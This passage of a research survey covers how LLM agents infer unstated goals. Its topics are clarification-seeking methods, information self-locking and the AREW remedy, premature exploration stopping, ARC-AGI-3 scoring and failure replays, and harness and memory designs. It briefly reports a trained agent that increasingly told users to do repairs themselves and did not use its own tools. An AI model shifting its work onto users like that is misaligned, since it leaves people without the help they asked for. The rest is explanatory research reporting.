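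### Telling a vague request from a difficult task

Simulating every answer to every question takes many model calls. In June 2026, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* proposed a method that needs fewer, because the agent gives two numbers in the same response in which it chooses its action. The first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). The second is the agent's confidence that the action will make progress. The agent must ask for clarification if the first number is at least 0.5. A single confidence score can't guide this choice well, because it may be low either when the request is vague or when the task is hard.

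The paper tests this on shopping tasks from WebShop and household tasks from ALFWorld. It makes half the tasks vague, for example by removing "black" and "leather" from a product request or by changing an instruction to "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks about a vague task, it receives the full request. The paper measures performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's requests for clarification that were needed) with recall (the share of vague tasks it asked about). The table shows averages over five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, and the last row follows from the definition of F1.

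| What the agent reports | F1, shopping | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its action | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| The same, kept in its history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Action confidence and request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Nothing, but it always asks | 0.67 | 0.67 |

It clearly helped to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but the agents still recognised vague requests poorly. They correctly decided whether to ask in 68% of household tasks but only 49% of shopping tasks, which is no better than chance. The results for GPT-OSS-120B imply that it asked questions about roughly 12 of 47 vague shopping requests and 37 of 44 complete ones. When it had trouble finding a product that met every requirement, it may have concluded that the request was unclear.

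An agent can also recognise vagueness without completing more tasks. DeepSeek's F1 on household tasks was similar with and without the extra rating (0.72 and 0.77), but its success rate fell from 54% to 23% when it had to give one. Across all models and benchmarks, average success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%. The paper attributes the decline to agents using their limited reasoning on whether the request was complete.

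The labels in this test are also a cruder measure than the value of information, because they count a request as vague whenever a detail is missing, even if the shopper would be happy with any colour.

### Training models to ask

Prompting alone seems to produce poor questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, models favour safe, generic questions unless they receive an explicit signal for reducing uncertainty.

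Li and colleagues provide such a signal during training. They use a separate, unchanging model to measure how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer:

reward = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A reply that has no bearing on the answer earns a reward of about zero. A second reward trains the model to decide when to ask, based on whether the researchers labelled the query ambiguous.

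Pranav M R and colleagues instead reward an assistant for recovering details they have removed from a detailed image description. They rewrite the rest of the description as a short request, and a simulated user who knows the full description answers the assistant's questions. The reward is the share of the removed details that appear in the assistant's final description.

They trained Qwen3-8B this way and then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. The trained version helped people match a reference image better than the untrained version did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the participants wrote their own requests and decided when to stop. But it doesn't show that the assistant had learned which details were most valuable. Weighting the details by importance barely changed the scores, perhaps because most of the details the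 researchers hid were important.

### Information self-locking

Developers often train agents with a single reward at the end of a task. Zou and colleagues found in March 2026 that this can keep an agent asking uninformative questions and updating its beliefs poorly, a problem they call information self-locking.

A simplified calculation shows how it happens. Let q be the probability that the agent asks an informative question and r the probability that it uses the reply correctly. Suppose it succeeds a quarter of the time without the information and three quarters of the time with it:

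P(success) = 0.25 + 0.5 × q × r

If r is 0.9, raising q by 0.1 increases the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. If r is 0.1, the increase is only half a point, easily lost among random differences between runs, so training does little to improve the agent's questions. Likewise, an agent that rarely hears anything informative gains little from learning to use replies. Zou and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, under several assumptions, for agents that start out bad at both asking questions and using the replies.

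They also observed the problem in practice. In one task, the agent learned a user's preferences by asking her to compare two items on a few attributes. If one item is better on every attribute, her choice reveals nothing about how she weighs them. During training, rewards rose but the agent did not learn to pick more informative comparisons. When the researchers kept the questions fixed and replaced the agent's belief updates with those of a stronger model or a hand-written rule, informative questions became more closely associated with success, because the agent's poor updating had obscured their value.

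In a medical task, Zou and colleagues replaced all the patient's answers with "Unknown". This lowered the agent's accuracy from 41% to 31% before training, but only from 61% to 56% afterwards. The trained agent made better diagnoses but relied less on the patient's answers and was more likely to stick to its first guess.

Their remedy, AREW, labels each step as helpful or unhelpful. A question is helpful if the reply contains new evidence, and a belief update is helpful if it raises the agent's confidence in the correct answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step an "advantage", an estimate of how much better things went than expected, which determines how strongly training encourages that step. AREW adds λ/m to the advantage of each of the m helpful steps in a run and subtracts λ/n from each of the n unhelpful ones, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The adjustments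 sum to zero, so they move credit between steps without changing the total. The table shows average rewards for Qwen2.5 7B on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Untrained | Final reward only | AREW for questions | AREW for questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 15 | 24 | 46 | 49 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 10 | 18 | 32 | 80 |
| Medical diagnosis | 39 | 51 | 57 | 61 |
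| Technical troubleshooting, hard version | 13 | 21 | 36 | 42 |

AREW also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average reward on telecom tasks in τ²-bench from 0.20 to 0.50. When trained with only a final reward, the model had increasingly told the user to carry out repairs instead of using its own tools.

AREW uses more information than ordinary training, including whether the agent's confidence in the correct answer rose at each step, so some of the gain may come simply from having extra supervision. Results also vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the feedback. When Zou and colleagues flipped half of the judgments at random, making them uninformative, the score on the three-attribute task was still 30 rather than 18. This 12-point difference is much smaller than the rise to 80, but large enough to cast doubt on some of the smaller gains.

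### Stopping exploration too early

An agent can also fail to gather evidence when it has nobody to ask. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6, and an untried one gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. If the agent has one choice left, it should take the 0.6. If it has ten, it should try the unknown option once and then stay with whichever is better, for an average total reward of 7.7 instead of 6. A greedy agent always takes the option that looks best so far, so it never tries the unknown one.

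*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three Gemma 2 models on problems of this kind, called multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between buttons with unknown average rewards. With ten buttons and 50 choices, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65% when they used written reasoning. Without it, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after the first ten choices. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%, although Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that 50 choices are too few for that many buttons.

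The largest model could calculate which button a better strategy favored, but it often did not choose that button. When asked to score each button with a bonus for having tried it less often, it identified the highest-scoring button correctly 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it chose the best button among those it had already tried. When the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, the largest model performed almost as well as a standard bandit algorithm. It could choose well with evidence about every button, but it did not collect that evidence by itself. Training the smallest model on rewards made it explore more, especially with a bonus for untried buttons, which raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

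Gemma 2 is an old model by now, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve, the best node in a tree, or the settings that satisfy the most hidden conditions. Each task contains traps, such as branches of the tree that start with high rewards and then barely improve. These are the results with 36 queries, where 1 is the best possible:

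| | Hidden curve | Tree | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning mode | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Simple search program | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The search programs are only a few lines long, but their designers knew where the traps were. Language models did better when JafariRaviz and colleagues divided the same number of queries between several independent runs and kept the best result, even though they prove that this cannot help an ideal agent on these tasks. It probably helps language models because each new run starts without the earlier commitment. Periodically replacing the history with a summary also helped.

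Agents can commit early to another agent as well as to an action. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents delegate work to one of two others over 50 rounds. The delegating agents usually settled on one within the first few rounds and kept using it, and in many runs it was the worse of the two.

How an option is described also affects whether an agent explores. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reports that models explore less when actions have meaningful names. This improves their results when the names match the rewards and makes them much worse when they don't. In the puzzle game, a bright square that looks like an exit could have the same effect, since an agent that is sure what the square is for has little reason to test anything else.

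## Discovering unstated goals in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's set of 135 puzzle games without instructions. The Foundation published 25 as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private. It uses half of the private games (the "semi-private" set) to test models through companies' interfaces and the other half for a competition.

### How the games hide their goals

On each turn, the agent receives a grid in up to 16 colours, sometimes with a short animation of what just happened, and replies with one action. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or click on any cell. Nothing changes until it acts. The standard prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", so the agent has to work out what counts as winning.

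*ARC-AGI-3* describes games whose designers tried to remove anything that would reveal the goal. The games rely only on basic knowledge of objects, geometry, simple physics and things that act with intent. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and a green object does not mean "go". Their titles are four-character codes, such as ls20, because a descriptive name could hint at the goal. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones and often add new ones. A player pressing keys at random wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts, so winning that level is only weak evidence of understanding.

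Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The paper's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people finished each one. A typical person might not finish them all.

### What an action count measures

The Foundation scores an agent by comparing its number of actions with a human baseline. For each level, it ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took and picks someone slightly below the middle, such as the third of four or five. If h is that person's number of actions and a is the agent's, the level's score is

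S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the person took 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent would score 0.1², or 1%, by the formula. In practice it would score nothing, because the Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions. The paper says a level's score cannot exceed 115%, although the printed formula allows 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2 and never finishes level 3 scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 10%.

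Counting actions is a way to measure how much experience the agent needed to form a usable belief. An agent can compare any number of hypotheses between moves without adding to the count, but it must act to get each new piece of evidence. Suppose a player who already knows the rules needs 12 actions to finish a level, a first-time player needs 20 and an agent needs 40. If all three carry out their plans equally well, the first-time player used 8 actions for learning and the agent used 28.

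The measure is imperfect because an agent may know the goal but pursue it clumsily, or may win by luck. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that once leading models understand a game's rules, they generally carry out a solution about as efficiently as people do. If so, most of their extra actions come from learning the rules and the goal.

The score also penalizes experiments on any one level. With a baseline of 10 actions, three extra moves to test a hypothesis lower the level's score from 100% to 59%. But early experiments can be worthwhile over a whole game. Taking 20 actions instead of 10 on level 1 of a five-level game lowers the total score by 5 percentage points, while failing the last level lowers it by 33. The agent's prompt doesn't include any of this information.

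### Winning levels without modelling the goal

Before the full release, the Foundation held a preview competition in 2025 with six games. It ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A program could therefore do well without any belief about the goal, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) demonstrated.

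Their program divides each frame into patches of a single colour and ranks the patches by how much they look like buttons. In games with a pointer, this reduces 4,096 possible clicks to a manageable number. It then builds a map in which every distinct frame is a point and every action is an arrow from one frame to the next. If the current frame has promising untried actions, the program picks one at random. Otherwise, it follows known arrows to the nearest frame that has one. When it runs out of promising actions, it moves on to less promising ones. It has no model of what wins a level and detects a win only when the next level appears.

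| Method | Actions per game | Private levels won | Public levels won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4,000 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 writing code | About 4,000 | 5 | Not reported |
| Graph search | 4,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Graph search | Up to 96,000 | 16 | 14 |

There were 52 levels. The figures for the search program and the random player are medians of five runs by Rudakov and colleagues, while the language model's result comes from a single official run. In its official run, the search program won only 12 private levels because of a programming error, but still came third.

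Winning levels in this preview therefore did not show that an agent had worked out the goal. The final scoring method largely fixes this problem. If a person beats a level in 20 actions and a search program takes 2,000, the program scores 0.01%, and the limit on actions would stop it long before it won. The search also failed on later levels of ls20 and another game, ft09, where there were too many possible frames to explore. On those levels, a player needs some idea of the goal to decide which frames are worth reaching.

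### Wrong theories in 160 replays

ARC Prize records each model's actions and reasoning, so it can also look for the beliefs behind a failure. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

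The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to reproduce a target pattern by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had found that one key turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container so that the paint would match the target, and it scored zero. In cn04, where the player fits shapes together, it found a useful way to rotate and place them by step 23. But it believed the shapes should overlap completely, and by step 60 it was watching a row of cells that it mistook for a progress bar.

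Sobotka and colleagues found a similar weakness in strategic games, where models could represent two facts separately but often failed to combine them. In cn04, the agent did not know the goal, and without that an agent can correctly predict what every key does but has no reason to prefer one arrangement of the shapes to another.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. The player actually has to change the shape of a key, by moving onto an object, until the key opens the exit. Across the replays, the models also interpreted games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others, then used their actions to test rules that did not apply. An agent that considers only versions of Breakout will settle on the one that best fits its observations, even though all of them are wrong.

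The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it often failed to turn it into a plan. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect and then kept returning to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

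This contrast may be partly an artefact of how GPT-5.5 was tested. It did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe its interpretations. A model asked to explain what it is considering may well name more possibilities. The analysis also does not include a count of how often each kind of failure occurred.

### A level won on the wrong theory

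Opus 4.7's attempt at the game ka59 is the clearest case of an agent learning the wrong lesson from a success. The first level has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus came to believe that a click teleported the character it was controlling. It still won the level in 37 actions, because a player could complete the level despite that mistake.

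The second level required the player to match shapes to outlines and push objects into place. Opus kept its theory about clicking and extended it into a rule that clicking on a target would fill that target. It never recovered, and it scored 2.04% on the game overall.

ARC Prize does not say what the click did, but it probably switched characters, which could look like a teleport to a player who expects to control only one. The numbers below are invented to show how each event should have changed the agent's beliefs. They assume that the winning moves had a 0.9 chance of success if clicks either teleported the character or switched characters, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. They also assume that a click on a target in level 2 had a 0.05 chance of failing to fill it if clicks teleported the character there, and a 0.95 chance otherwise.

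| What a click does | Before the win | After winning level 1 | After one failed click in level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleports the character | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Switches characters | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Something else | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Winning rightly makes the teleport theory more probable, because it counts against most of the other possibilities. But it doesn't change how probable teleporting is relative to switching, so a single failed click in level 2 should have reversed which of the two was more probable.

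The result is different for an agent that never thought of switching. If it starts with the same odds between teleporting and "something else", the win raises its probability for teleporting to 0.94, and the failed click lowers it only to 0.44. The agent also has no specific alternative to act on, so it may be tempted to revise the old theory, as Opus did.

A single click on an empty cell during level 1 could have prevented this. The click would have moved the character there if clicking teleported it, but would probably have done nothing if clicking only switched characters. But Opus had no obvious reason to test a theory that was working. ARC Prize concludes that models will carry such misconceptions forward unless something makes them check why they won.

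Opus's play in ar25 shows that a model can also lose a correct theory. It understood the mirrored movement by step 4 and won the first level. In the second, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes and flipping shapes. ARC Prize groups this case with ka59, although in ar25 the model read the first level correctly and went wrong in applying that reading when the rules grew more complicated.

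### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Scores rose quickly between March and September 2026. According to the paper's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at release, 0.50%. Alberto's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July record.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
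| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from the Foundation's Standard harness, a minimal interface in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. No higher score with that harness seems to have appeared by early October. Another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, raised Astra's best score to 99.9%. With that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

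The earliest scores are not exactly comparable with the later ones. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, with Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. The Foundation later adopted a less demanding baseline, which may explain why Opus's score doubled. Changes of this size are small compared with the rise to 62.7%.

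Astra's score with the Standard harness also varied with how much it reasoned. It scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 54.8% at "high", 38.6% at "medium" and 17.5% at "low". Reasoning seems to help, as it did in ProteinWorld, but not consistently. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2%, about twice its score at "low".

Difficulty reading the grid was probably not what held the earlier models back. Before the release, the Foundation tested Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University that let the model use Python to search its history. In a variant of one game, TR87, its score rose from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The model could therefore read the grid and return valid actions, at least in TR87. The paper argues that specially designed harnesses add strategies that work on some games but don't carry over to others. ARC Prize (2026)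 reports that Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition, found that its model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it was left to improvise.

The rise could mean that models became better at inferring unfamiliar goals, or that the games became more familiar to them. The Foundation has reason to worry about the second explanation. When it tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC data. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but developers can still train models on large numbers of similar games.

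Such training, with practice on many similar games, would give a model a better prior, which saves actions just as better updating does. In the earlier example, the true goal had a prior of 1 in 1,000, and the agent gave it a probability of only 0.27 after two observations. With a prior of 0.1, that probability would have been 0.98. The agent with the higher prior would score much higher even if both updated perfectly. The Decoder named targeted training as a plausible factor in Opus 5's jump, which Anthropic had not explained, and reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

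A better prior is useful, and people bring one to these games too. But it would help less with goals very unlike those in the training games. The private games test this only to the extent that they differ from what the models were trained on.

Astra's records show that it did some of what Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed to do. With the Standard harness, it wrote compact notes that recorded objects, rules and planned sequences of moves in its own notation. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to predict fights and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. An agent that makes such comparisons can find out that its theory of a game is wrong even when it is about to win a level.

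### People thinking aloud

People's recorded moves reveal their beliefs no better than an agent's moves do. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* therefore asked paid participants to think aloud continuously while playing the 25 public games. A message reminded anyone who went silent for about ten seconds to keep talking. The dataset has 144 successful games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions matched to what the players were saying.

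For comparison, the researchers collected 250 published attempts by language models. Their main error analysis uses 119 successful attempts, in which Claude and GPT models played with one of three harnesses (VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World). The researchers listed 354 mechanisms in the games, such as a rule that clicking on a green support removes it, and added code to detect when each mechanism first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the records and judged when each player had understood each mechanism. A manual check confirmed 97 of 100 such judgments.

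| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Successful games | 144 | 119 |
| Wrong conclusions about a mechanism | 15 | 593 |
| Later corrected | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Times the player did not understand a rule and offered no explanation | 79 | 29 |
| Times the player had not determined the goal | 57 | 83 |
| Named at least one candidate goal | 36 (63%) | 79 (95%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal | 1,002 | 822 |
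| Later recovered | 916 (91%) | 728 (89%) |

A wrong conclusion here means a belief the player had accepted, not a passing guess. One participant in cn04 thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. The participant later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough, and withdrew the earlier explanation.

The correction rates look almost identical, but 15 human errors are too few for a close comparison. If the errors were independent, the true human correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%. The models' much larger number of errors also doesn't show that they misunderstood more, because their written reasoning, code and notes contain many explicit claims that a researcher can check, while a person may say "oh, I see" and move on.

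The researchers found no correction for the models' remaining 142 wrong conclusions, yet every one of those games ended in a win. Some corrections may have gone unrecorded, and some of the mechanisms may not have mattered much. Even so, the figure suggests that the ka59 case was not isolated. Models, and occasionally people, can finish a game while still believing something false about how it works.

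When they did not know the goal, models nearly always stated at least one possible goal, while people stated none in more than a third of cases. In ar25, for example, Claude with the Schema harness wrote that the goal was unknown, listed possibilities such as aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template, and used the results of its moves to identify the right one. An agent that has listed possible goals can choose moves that help distinguish between them. But these counts do not show whether the true goal was among those listed or how strongly the model favoured each one, and people may have had hunches they did not state.

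People were more willing than the models to act without a hypothesis. Of the actions people took to gather information, 41% explored something unfamiliar just to see what would happen, compared with 11% for the models. In both groups, about 49% of these actions tested a specific hypothesis. The gap in open exploration may be smaller than it looks, because more than a third of the models' information-gathering actions served several purposes, and the researchers counted those separately.

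Familiar analogies were about equally common in both groups, appearing in 26% of the human games and 22% of the models' games. One person playing BP35 took an object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the game did not respond as expected. A model usefully compared ft09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also changes its neighbours. So GPT-5.5's mistake in ls20 was to keep testing Breakout's rules after they had failed, not to think of Breakout in the first place.

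After a mechanism first affected the game, people took an average of 91 actions to understand it, compared with 24 for models with harnesses. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because people were told that a detailed commentary mattered more than speed. Half of the human games contained rough descriptions, such as that an enemy "follows" the player, without the exact delay, compared with only 14% of the models' games. A rough description can be enough to choose the next move, and leaving out details avoids getting them wrong.

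All the correction rates come from wins, which probably makes both groups look better at revising their beliefs than they are. Suppose players correct half of their wrong conclusions, and win 90% of games after a correction but 30% without one. In 100 games with one wrong conclusion each, they would win 45 after a correction and 15 without one, so a researcher who looked only at the wins would find that players had corrected 75% of their errors. The models also played with different harnesses, budgets and amounts of visible reasoning, so the study does not show that any particular harness improved learning.

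### What predictable games leave out

The games in the 2025 preview were deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always had the same result. ARC Prize describes the full benchmark as deterministic too. An agent can therefore learn what an action does in a given situation from one clear observation, and it learns nothing by repeating the action there. It can do well by abandoning a hypothesis after a single failure.

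That policy would work badly in a game that involves chance. In the worked example of the green square, the agent's probability for the goal it thought most likely fell from 0.6 to 0.07 when the level did not end. If reaching the right square ended the level only 70% of the time, the same failure should lower the probability only to 0.32, and it would take three failures to bring it down to about 0.05. The agent would have to try the same move again and judge whether it had been unlucky or wrong. It would have to do the same when interpreting people's choices, because they are inconsistent.

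ARC-AGI-3 includes little hidden information. The agent can usually see the whole board, although Rudakov and colleagues note that the last level of ls20 shows only part of it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* recommends that future benchmarks borrow from AutumnBench, by Warrier and colleagues (2026), which includes hidden states and random outcomes. An agent in AutumnBench may need to combine evidence from many actions to infer a cause it never sees.

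Warrier and colleagues' WorldTest also separates learning about an environment from using that knowledge, which the agent has to do later in other tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, exploration and execution happen in the same level and contribute to the same count, so an agent can win by chance before it understands the game. A separate test would have required Opus 4.7 to apply its theory of what the click does in ka59 to a task where a false theory would fail.

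The games also give the agent an unusually helpful signal, since a level ends when the agent reaches the goal and continues otherwise. An agent that books a traveller's flight for the wrong day may get no such signal.

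## Keeping a belief from one step to the next

An agent keeps what it has learned about its goal only if the harness carries forward the evidence or a belief based on it. Harnesses have several options:

| What the harness carries forward | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|
| The full history of actions and observations | The reasoning behind earlier moves, and useful facts buried among irrelevant ones |
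| A truncated history | The oldest evidence |
| The history with the model's private reasoning | Little at first, but the reasoning takes up space and can preserve old mistakes |
| A written summary | Details, alternatives and degrees of confidence |
| An internal representation (lists of numbers instead of text) | Anything that training did not teach it to keep, and people cannot read it to check |

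An agent that loses old evidence can return to a goal it had good reason to abandon. In the puzzle game's worked example, the agent failed at the green square and then at the pattern, so it should now give these goals probabilities of 0.21 and 0.11. If the first failure has dropped out of the context and the agent starts again from its original assumptions, it will give the green square a probability of 0.84 and walk back to it.

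A summary that records only a conclusion causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent notes after its first failure that the goal is to match the pattern. It later takes this note to mean that this goal is 98% likely, and splits the remaining 2% equally between the other goals. When it completes the pattern and the level continues, it will still give that goal a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.11.

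### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of changing how a harness handled old context. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief accompanying notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages.

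In July 2026, OpenAI tested a harness that kept the reasoning in the context and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. With the new harness, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

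OpenAI used the same model with both harnesses, so the lower score understated how well the model could work out a game. The company noticed that the model thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies once it could see its earlier reasoning. But the scores show only the combined effect of the two changes. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its model was better than the benchmark suggested.

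ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it ran its own comparison with GPT-6 Astra in September. With the Standard harness, Astra had only its own notes to rely on, while the Provider Adapter harness preserved its private reasoning and used compaction for longer conversations. These are Astra's scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
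|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use the "max" setting. The reasoning setting hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter harness. The gap was still more than 60 percentage points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Something else in the Provider Adapter harness, probably how it handles the conversation history, must therefore explain much of the difference.

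These figures say nothing about how much better Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 38.3% comes from the public games.

OpenAI concludes that benchmark scores measure the harness as well as the model, and it recommends testing models with the settings that companies use in their products. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that it provides all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to preserve. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It now reports scores for both harnesses.

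Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. A business that wants to know how well an agent will learn an unfamiliar task should look at results from the harness it will use. But writing good notes is a useful skill, since an agent may have to hand its work to a person or another model that can't see its private reasoning. A low score with the Standard harness does not show whether the model failed to infer the goal or inferred it and then left it out of its notes. The second problem may explain some of GPT-5.5's apparent confusion in ARC Prize's replays, such as its repeated returns to Tetris and Frogger.

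Remembering more isn't always better, since the models that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested explored more successfully when a summary periodically replaced their history.

### Acting only on a written belief

In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that keeps only a written account of what it believes. Their harness calls the model twice at each step. In the first call, the model receives the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief. In the second, it receives only the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action. If the belief were complete, the model would not need the rest of the history.

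The researchers tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on five tasks: guessing a secret word in Wordle, guessing a four-digit code in Mastermind, playing Twenty Questions, guessing a city, and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. Compared with the same model using its full history, success fell by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3, depending on the task. Where the drop was large, models generally did better if they wrote the belief but could also see the history. The drop therefore came mainly from needed information that the models had left out of the belief or got wrong, rather than from having to write one.

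Errors were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, where each result takes careful reasoning to interpret. Sometimes a model drew a false conclusion, such as that the secret code could not contain repeated characters, and passed it on to every later step. That mistake rules out 4,960 of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes. Other times, a model recorded interactions that had never happened. With the full history, it could have checked for either kind of error.

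The models corrected themselves when a new result contradicted their belief, but they could not always make up for the wasted turns. A faulty belief can also lead an agent to repeat itself. If the belief omits a question the agent has already asked, the agent cannot detect that asking it again would add no information.

By step 20, the beliefs were on average 21% as long as the full history for V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini. Gemini's percentage was higher because it copied every answer word for word in two of the guessing games. Even counting the extra call, R1 used 24% fewer reasoning tokens per step because it no longer had to reconstruct its belief before choosing an action.

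Training can make such beliefs more complete. Lidayan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a vague description of a program and let it ask a simulated user up to ten questions before writing the code. During training, they graded each new belief by how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest reply from it:

grade = ln P(latest observation | old belief, last action, new belief)

Suppose the user replies that the program should ignore capital letters. If the new belief leaves this out, the reply will be harder for the model to reconstruct, and the belief will get a lower grade.

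| What the trained agent acted on | Tests passed | Longest context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 51.9% | 1,408 |
| Written belief | 45.5% | 420 |
| Written belief, with grading | 47.9% | 601 |

Grading made the beliefs longer and closed over a third of the gap in tests passed. But it rewards an agent for keeping information, not for interpreting it correctly. A belief that copied the user's reply would get a good grade even if the agent had misunderstood what she wanted. In a simplified version of Wordle, a program could calculate which characters were still possible at each position, so the researchers graded beliefs against that result. The trained agent then needed slightly fewer guesses than one with the full history. Nobody can calculate the correct belief for most vague requests.

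### Tracking progress or tracking alternatives

An agent can record how far it has got instead of rewriting its whole belief at each step. In *PABU*, the model's memory contains the user's request, a short description of the current stage of the task, the actions it has tried at that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. At each step, the model decides whether to save the latest observation, states its progress and chooses an action. When it completes a stage, it moves on to a new description and starts a new list of attempted actions.

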